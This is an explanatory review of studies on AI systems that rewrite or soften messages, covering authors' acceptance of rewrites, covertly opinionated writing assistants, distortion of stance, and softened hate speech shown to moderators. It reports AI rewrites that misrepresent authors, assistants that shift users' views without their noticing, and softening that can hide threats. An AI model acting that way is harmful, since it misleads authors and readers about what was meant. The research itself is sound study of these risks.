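Thirty-five Weibo users tried DeMod for a week and requested four to five rewrites each on average. They could enter any text, so some of the posts may have been written only to test the tool. Over 65 per cent gave the rewrites 4 or 5 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. Seven people said they were unwilling to accept the rewrites.

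Some users wrote in their comments that the emotion changed a lot. One complaint was that DeMod often altered the intent completely, "changing a critical attitude to a neutral or even positive one". Results from sentiment classifiers and outside raters had suggested that rewriting has this effect, and here the people who wrote the messages reported it themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't say how many users made this complaint.

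The paper's demonstration has a milder version of the problem. In an invented post, the author says that some celebrities' fans "bully" female artists and are "repulsive". In DeMod's version, the fans' attitude is "perplexing" and the fans are "truly troubling". The author still disapproves of the fans but no longer accuses them of bullying.

Authors may welcome some softening. One user said that the simulated reactions "made me realize I shouldn't express so much emotion". But this user reconsidered after seeing how readers might respond, rather than finding that a model had already removed the emotion.

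DeMod users who thought the rewrites matched their personal style were more likely to accept them (p = 0.04). The link between acceptance and keeping the meaning was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). This is roughly the opposite of the vaccine experiment, where willingness to post was predicted by whether a message reflected the author's genuine thoughts, but not by whether it reflected their genuine tone. With 35 users and many separate tests, DeMod's result could easily be due to chance. Together, the two studies give no good reason to think that authors care only about style or only about meaning.

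Before building their tool, Li, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 30 people, and 28 wanted suggested revisions. But one person said that a revision that was too formal didn't belong on their social media, and another wanted suggestions, "not publishing directly". After the trial, 26 of the 35 users named detection as a function they liked and 17 named rewriting, so more of them apparently valued learning what was wrong with a post than having it reworded.

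### Politer messages to an opponent

Those authors all judged their text without seeing how anyone responded to it. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) offered rewrites during live conversations. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people and paired those who wanted stricter US gun laws with those who didn't. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The suggestions came with that person's first message of more than four words and then on every other turn.

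Each time, the assistant offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one made the message more polite. The author could send an alternative as written, edit it first, or keep the original. The assistant made suggestions whatever the tone of the message, so many of the originals were probably already civil.

It isn't clear how often people accepted the suggestions. Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted two-thirds of 2,742 suggestions, or 1,798. But they also analysed all the original messages that a suggestion had replaced, and there were only 899, exactly half as many. If 1,798 counts every message twice, once before and once after rewriting, people accepted only about a third. If 2,742 is doubled too, two-thirds is still correct.

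The assistant mainly benefited the user's conversation partner. People whose partner had received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. Their willingness to respect political opponents in general was also about 2.5 points higher, or about 6 points higher if their partner had received all four planned sets. Users of the assistant didn't report a better conversation, but they too became more willing to respect opponents. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no lasting effect.

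Opinions on gun policy shifted slightly on average in the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it.

Nobody asked the message authors whether the AI versions they sent still said what they meant. Their choice to send these versions is some evidence that they found them acceptable. But the AI versions contained more hedges, more agreement and more positive emotion than the originals, so some change in meaning is likely. To check that rewriting preserved the content, Argyle and colleagues grouped the messages by topic using embeddings and found the same mix of topics before and after. Like other measures based on embeddings, this test could easily miss a weaker stance. Some partners may have felt better understood partly because they were reading milder disagreement.

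### Approving a version that has changed

Authors can also approve a text that misrepresents them. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph on each of three political proposals. A language model then wrote a version from the person's paragraph, their notes or just a number showing how strongly they agreed. The researchers told people to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own paragraph.

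People edited the AI version only 23 per cent of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph 63 per cent of the time. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. But other people who read the AI versions thought the writers were more extreme, more confident and less angry. The writers had approved versions that made them seem more extreme, though most said they didn't want AI to do this to their political stance. On average, they rated its acceptability at 35 out of 100.

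This drift made the emotion calmer and the stance stronger. A complaint that changed the same way would sound less angry but make a broader claim. For example, "I'm furious, I was late twice this week" might become "The timetable is failing passengers across the city", which is harder to defend.

Röttger and colleagues measured the change from each person's own paragraph, but somebody who writes hesitantly may hold a firmer view than their paragraph expresses, so the AI version may sometimes have been more accurate. However, if every change had brought the text closer to the writer's real opinion, protecting the original stance should have made the text less accurate, which is hard to believe for most people. The participants were also paid volunteers with nothing at stake, and they might have edited more carefully if their names had been on the result.

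In a second study, 669 people wrote under the same conditions, and some saw a pop-up listing ways AI tends to distort people's writing. Those who saw it edited no more than the others and liked the AI versions just as much.

A third study tried two ways to reduce the distortion in the text. Instructing the model to preserve the author's stance didn't reduce it significantly. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to be closest to the author's stance cut it by more than half, but the share of people who preferred the AI version fell from 59 to 49 per cent. The chosen versions also made authors seem less clear and confident, qualities people had liked conveying. A company that trains its rewriting system on authors' preferences could therefore increase the distortion.

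### Whether the author's own opinion moves

The author's opinion might also change to match the new text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, which they could accept word by word or ignore. The researchers had set the suggestions to favor either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad, without telling the participants.

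In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. An assistant critical of social media shifted answers the other way by a similar amount. The effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and were measured soon after the writing. But few people noticed the bias. Even when the assistant's suggestions contradicted their own view, only 30 per cent said the suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

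*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two newer experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. According to Scientific American, people again tended not to notice the bias, or that their own thinking had changed. Mor Naaman, who worked on this research and the 2023 study, told the magazine that warning people about the bias before or after the task did not help.

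A system that only softens wording might have a similar effect because people partly work out what they think from what they do (self-perception theory). Someone who agrees to post that the timetable "isn't ideal" may come to feel less strongly about it. This seems most likely when their original opinion wasn't firm.

An opinionated assistant supplies arguments for one side while the person is still deciding what to write. A softening system gets a finished complaint and, if it works properly, adds no arguments. If the assistant's influence comes mostly from its arguments, milder wording alone should influence people less. Jakesch and colleagues couldn't establish how the influence worked, but they doubt that arguments explain all of it, because the assistant affected people's posts from the first sentence instead of winning them over gradually. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people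 writing with an opinionated assistant, cautions that the persuasive effects may not extend to more neutral tools.

The gun-control chats are the closest thing to a test, since their assistant changed how people argued without taking a side, and it produced no extra change in their policy views. However, people tend to hold firm views about guns, while Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic where views were less entrenched. The policy questions also measured people's positions, not their anger. A softening system could leave someone opposed to the timetable but less bothered by it. The assistant's users did become more respectful towards opponents, which could be a change of this kind or the result of a more pleasant conversation.

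An over-polite rewrite is riskier than a careful local edit. If a model rewrites a complaint about a bus service and adds praise for the timetable or an excuse for the company, the author reads a new argument for the other side, much as they would with an opinionated assistant.

### Rewrites the author can't refuse

In all of these studies, people could reject the AI's words, and apart from DeMod's users, most were not trying to post anything offensive. The studies therefore provide very little evidence about how people see imposed rewrites of offensive text, such as the messages Roblox sends after replacing a player's swearing. Public reaction to Roblox's system has come mainly from commentators, so it doesn't establish how players see the rewrites of their own messages.

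The refusals give some idea of how often an imposed system would send AI versions against people's wishes. In the gun-control chats, people turned down at least a third of the suggestions, even though they had three to choose from each time. The British writers preferred their own paragraph to the AI's in 16 per cent of cases, and a fifth of DeMod's users were unwilling to accept its modified posts. The refusal rate for angry complaints could be higher, because rewriting would remove more feeling, or lower, because some authors would be glad to have been stopped.

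The timing of the question may also matter. An author who is still furious may reject a mild version that they would welcome the next day. DeMod's users filled in their questionnaire after a week, which gave them time to calm down but also to forget exactly what they had meant.

People may also judge the same sentence differently depending on whether they could refuse it. Someone who picks "This update is awful" from a list has accepted it as their own words, but they may feel misquoted if a platform sends it for them. Researchers could test this in a simulated chat by rewriting every participant's angry message in the same way, letting only half of them refuse the rewrite, and asking both groups whether it does what they wanted the original to do. If those who couldn't refuse objected much more often, approval of offered rewrites would be a poor guide to how people feel about imposed ones.

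## How readers judge rewritten messages

Authors can compare a rewrite with what they meant, but most readers see only the new wording and have to infer from it what the author thinks and how the author feels about them. Readers may judge how pleasant the text is, how faithful it is to what the author meant, and how well-meaning the author is. A rewrite can rate high on one of these and low on another, but studies often merge them by asking which version is "better" or "more appropriate".

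Suppose a neighbour writes, "Park outside my house again and I'll smash your fucking windscreen." Here are three invented versions the recipient might see instead.

| What the reader sees | Pleasant? | Faithful? | Likely view of the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Park outside my house again and I'll smash your windscreen." | no | yes, with slightly less anger | hostile, which is correct |
| A notice: "This message threatens damage to your car." | no | yes about the threat, but it omits the parking | hostile, which is correct |
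| "Please don't park outside my house again, as your windscreen could get broken." | yes | no, although it keeps the request and the windscreen | considerate, which is wrong |

The polite version turns a threat into advice, perhaps about falling branches, and the recipient might be grateful for it. Raters would clearly find it more pleasant than the original, and some might even say it keeps the meaning, because it makes the same request and mentions the same damage.

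Softer wording seems to change how authors come across. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024) used a language model to make replies sound more receptive, or open to the other person's view. Readers rated the rewritten replies as more receptive, and the rewriting appeared to work better when the original reply was more toxic. The impression of openness may therefore be least accurate for the most hostile authors. In the gun-control chats, the authors chose to send the politer versions, which is a small sign of goodwill, whereas a rewrite imposed on an author is not.

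A reply can seem much friendlier even if its verdict stays the same, so checking only the verdict would miss the change. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) took replies telling people they were in the wrong and rewrote them to sound more receptive without changing that conclusion. For 50 human-written replies, the receptiveness score rose by an average of 2.7 standard deviations. The researchers kept only replies whose score rose by at least one standard deviation, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

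### Liu's comparison of rewriting and removal

In the doctoral dissertation *TST-IOC*, Liu (2023) asked English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare automatic rewriting with the older method of removing offensive words. They read 50 offensive sentences alongside each method's output and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the output was inoffensive, kept the original content and was readable. They also rated whether they accepted it, were satisfied with it and found it useful.

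Liu's own system was trained on 88,278 pairs of offensive and inoffensive tweets. To make each pair, software hid the offensive word and a language model generated ten replacements. For "The whole article is bullshit", the replacements included "fake" and "boring", but also "compelling" and "informative". The software discarded any offensive candidates and kept the sentence with the highest BERTScore. This procedure doesn't favour criticism over praise, so it could reverse an author's stance.

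Full removal deletes the offensive words, while partial removal masks them, as in "f***". Content control deletes a sentence if it has too many offensive words and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The other three methods are rewriting models. ParaGeDi was built for detoxification, T5 is a general paraphraser, and the third model was trained without matched pairs.

| Method | Inoffensive | Same content | Readable | Accepted | Satisfied | Useful |
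|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal | 5.60 | 3.88 | 2.34 | 1.78 | 1.64 | 2.78 |
| Partial removal | 5.44 | 3.34 | 3.14 | 3.86 | 3.54 | 4.22 |
| Content control | 2.02 | 6.04 | 2.88 | 3.22 | 3.02 | 2.34 |
| Model without pairs | 2.22 | 1.46 | 3.76 | 2.92 | 3.22 | 4.32 |
| T5 paraphraser | 1.34 | 2.68 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.66 | 3.88 |
| ParaGeDi | 5.06 | 3.64 | 3.86 | 4.76 | 4.98 | 4.66 |
| Liu's system | 5.82 | 5.98 | 3.46 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.84 |

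Liu's system scored highest on acceptance, usefulness and removing offence, and ParaGeDi scored highest on readability and satisfaction. Content control scored highest on content, but only because it left most sentences unchanged. Both Liu's system and ParaGeDi scored higher than full and partial removal on acceptance, satisfaction and usefulness. The two systems differ by at most 0.22 on these three measures, and the tables give no margins of error, so neither is clearly better.

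People strongly disliked full removal, even though it eliminated nearly all the offence. They preferred masking, which at least shows where a word was. Oddly, they rated masking lower than removal for content, although a masked sentence contains everything the shortened one does.

Acceptance seems to have depended mostly on whether the output read like a proper sentence. The T5 paraphraser's outputs were the most offensive and kept little of the content, but people accepted them more readily than either kind of removal. Across the seven averages in the table, acceptance correlates at 0.72 with readability, 0.22 with content and 0.12 with the removal of offence. Seven methods are too few to prove much, but a high acceptance score doesn't show that a rewrite is faithful.

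The human ratings often differed from the automatic scores. An offence classifier judged 99 per cent of sentences inoffensive when the offensive words were fully removed, but only 34 per cent when they were masked. People rated the two versions almost equally inoffensive. They apparently didn't mind the masked words much, although Liu argues that masking fails to protect readers because they can guess the word.

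Liu measured how much content the rewrites kept using BLEU, an automatic score based on the word sequences that two texts share. Full removal scored 79.6 and Liu's system 78.5, but people rated Liu's system 2.1 points higher on the seven-point scale. ParaGeDi scored only 18.2 on BLEU, yet people thought it kept about as much content as full removal did. Automatic scores matched human ratings much better on readability, where a grammar checker's results put the methods in nearly the same order as people did.

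These raters saw the originals, so they could check whether a rewrite was faithful. The study therefore doesn't show whether someone who sees only the rewrite would understand what the author meant. Neither this study nor the preference tests with Chinese and English messages measured what people thought of the author.

### Moderators who read softened hate speech

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested softening text on the reader's screen as a way to protect content moderators from the large amount of abuse they read at work. They had 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, act as moderators for an invented Korean news site. Each person read 100 real comments, half of them hate speech, rated how hateful each was from 1 to 5, and decided whether to delete it.

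The participants were split into four equal groups. A control group saw the original comments, with the targets and offensive words marked. A second group saw the comments with a grey box hiding the target. A third group saw comments in which GPT-4o had replaced only the offensive expressions with softer wording. In "As expected, Korea's downfall is once again caused by women", for example, "downfall" became "embarrassing moment". The last group saw comments with both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

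| Group | Severity of hate speech | Correct decisions (%) | Hate speech deleted (%) | Normal comments deleted (%, approximate) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 3.94 | 79 | 62 | 4 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 75 | 54 | 4 | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 3.66 | 80 | 67 | 7 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 79 | 71 | 13 | 25.2 |

All three kinds of change made the hate speech seem about 0.3 to 0.4 points less severe. The difference was statistically significant and appeared even in the group that could look at the originals.

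Park, Kim and colleagues conclude that HateBuffer did not reduce accuracy and slightly increased the share of hate speech that people deleted. But none of the differences on either measure was statistically significant, and with 20 people per group the study could easily have missed a real effect. Compared with the original wording, softened wording could plausibly have made decisions from 6 percentage points less accurate to 8 points more accurate.

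The extra deletions may also reflect suspicion more than better judgement. The paper doesn't report how many normal comments people deleted, but its other figures imply it. Half the comments were hate speech, so accuracy is the average of the share of hate speech deleted and the share of normal comments kept. The control group must have kept about 96 per cent of the normal comments (2 × 79 − 62), while the group that could reveal the originals kept about 87 per cent. One participant who saw softened comments described deleting many of them after "imagining the worst-case scenario".

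The software didn't measurably improve people's wellbeing. On a scale from −24 to 24, where higher scores mean more positive feelings, the control group fell from 12.0 to 2.0 during the task, and the group with softened wording fell from 10.4 to 0.2. Fatigue rose in every group, and the groups didn't differ significantly on either measure. Yet 75 per cent of those who saw softened wording thought it had protected their wellbeing. In interviews, some said it kept them from absorbing the commenters' prejudices.

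The benefit may have been real but too small to detect in a session of less than half an hour. Softening also added about eight minutes to the task, partly because people tried to guess the commenter's original words. Less hateful wording may have reduced their distress while the guessing tired them out.

### When a reader misses a threat

In the interviews, people who had seen hidden targets or softened wording reviewed their decisions and wanted to delete some comments they had kept. These comments often contained slurs that the software had hidden or replaced with neutral terms. Without the slurs, which were the evidence of hatred, the comments had looked like ordinary opinions.

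Underestimating a comment's severity may lead a moderator to leave it online. The stakes are higher with threats, because the person threatened may not take precautions or ask for help. HateBuffer's results show that softening lowers perceived severity, which a threatened person relies on to judge the danger. The results don't include a separate test of threats, so they can't show how often softening would lead someone to underestimate one.

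Letting readers reveal the original helps only if they think to look. Half of the interviewees who had this option used it often, because they couldn't judge a comment from the softened version. One opened the original only twice, to avoid stress. These interviewees knew their job was to find hate speech, so they had much more reason to check than the recipient of the polite message about parking would.

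A content warning is safer than a rewrite, which can make a hostile author sound friendly. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is Not Bliss*, showed 23 disabled social media users several designs for filtering abuse about disability, including one that used AI to rephrase comments. Participants favoured content warnings, which let them decide whether to read the abuse, and doubted that AI would be accurate. Heung and colleagues suggest that filters should notify people of death threats. The participants were discussing mock-ups, so their views might change after months of using the filters on real abuse.

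At least one company already softens messages for the recipient. BestInterest, an app for separated parents, advertises that it will "filter and neutralize emotionally charged messages before you see them". It works even if only one parent uses it, so the other may not know the software is rewording their messages. Testimonials on its app-store page describe relief from harassment, but a parent may also need to know exactly how hostile or threatening the other parent is.

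*LLMediator* (2023), which presents a tool for settling disputes online, discusses the option of sending reworded messages straight to the other side. It warns that inaccuracies could cause misunderstandings, and questions whether it is fair to put words in someone's mouth.

### Rewriting posts inside people's feeds

Browser extensions let researchers change what people see on social media without the platform's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to such experiments, explains that an extension could subtly reframe posts to sound more positive or less aggressive. But the experiment it describes, with 1,256 X users, changed only the order of posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), in which 9,386 people kept an extension installed for at least a week, also tested ways of ranking posts.

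*Social-Annotate* (Najafi, Uluturk and Varol, 2026) presents an extension for researchers that can reword posts politely. In "aware" mode, readers get a button that shows the original, while in "blind" mode they don't know whether anything has changed. The paper describes the software and has no results on how readers respond.

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, completed a study in live feeds of an extension meant to shield users from distressing content, not to make posts more polite. Users describe what distresses them, such as a phobia or a reminder of a trauma. The extension then blurs, rewrites or covers matching text, and alters images, for that user alone. Fifteen people tried it on Reddit in sessions of about an hour. They felt more in control and considered the label on every altered post essential for telling what was real.

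The study provides little evidence about rewritten text, because the extension often covered a text post with a warning instead of rewriting it. If a whole post was about the distressing subject, no rewrite could avoid the subject and keep the meaning. In a follow-up, 12 of the participants compared different alterations of the same posts. One said that blurred text "makes me want to know more", while another valued a warning that explained why the software had hidden an image. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh suggest using the same approach to soften hostile political posts, but do not settle when softening a post would misrepresent its author.

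There doesn't seem to be a completed experiment that rewrote hostile posts in people's own feeds and measured what those readers then thought of the authors. The British study of AI-written opinions comes closest to testing whether readers understand what an author meant. In that study, the AI versions gave readers a distorted impression of the authors.

In a direct test, researchers would randomly show each reader an original post, a labelled rewrite or an unlabelled rewrite. They would ask separately how pleasant the text is, what the author meant and how the author feels towards the reader, then compare the last two answers with the author's own account. Measuring the full effect requires unlabelled rewrites, but these would give people false impressions of friends, relatives or neighbours. Researchers could avoid this by using strangers' posts in a simulated feed, or correct it by showing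 everyone the originals afterwards, before anyone acts on a misreading such as mistaking a threat for advice.
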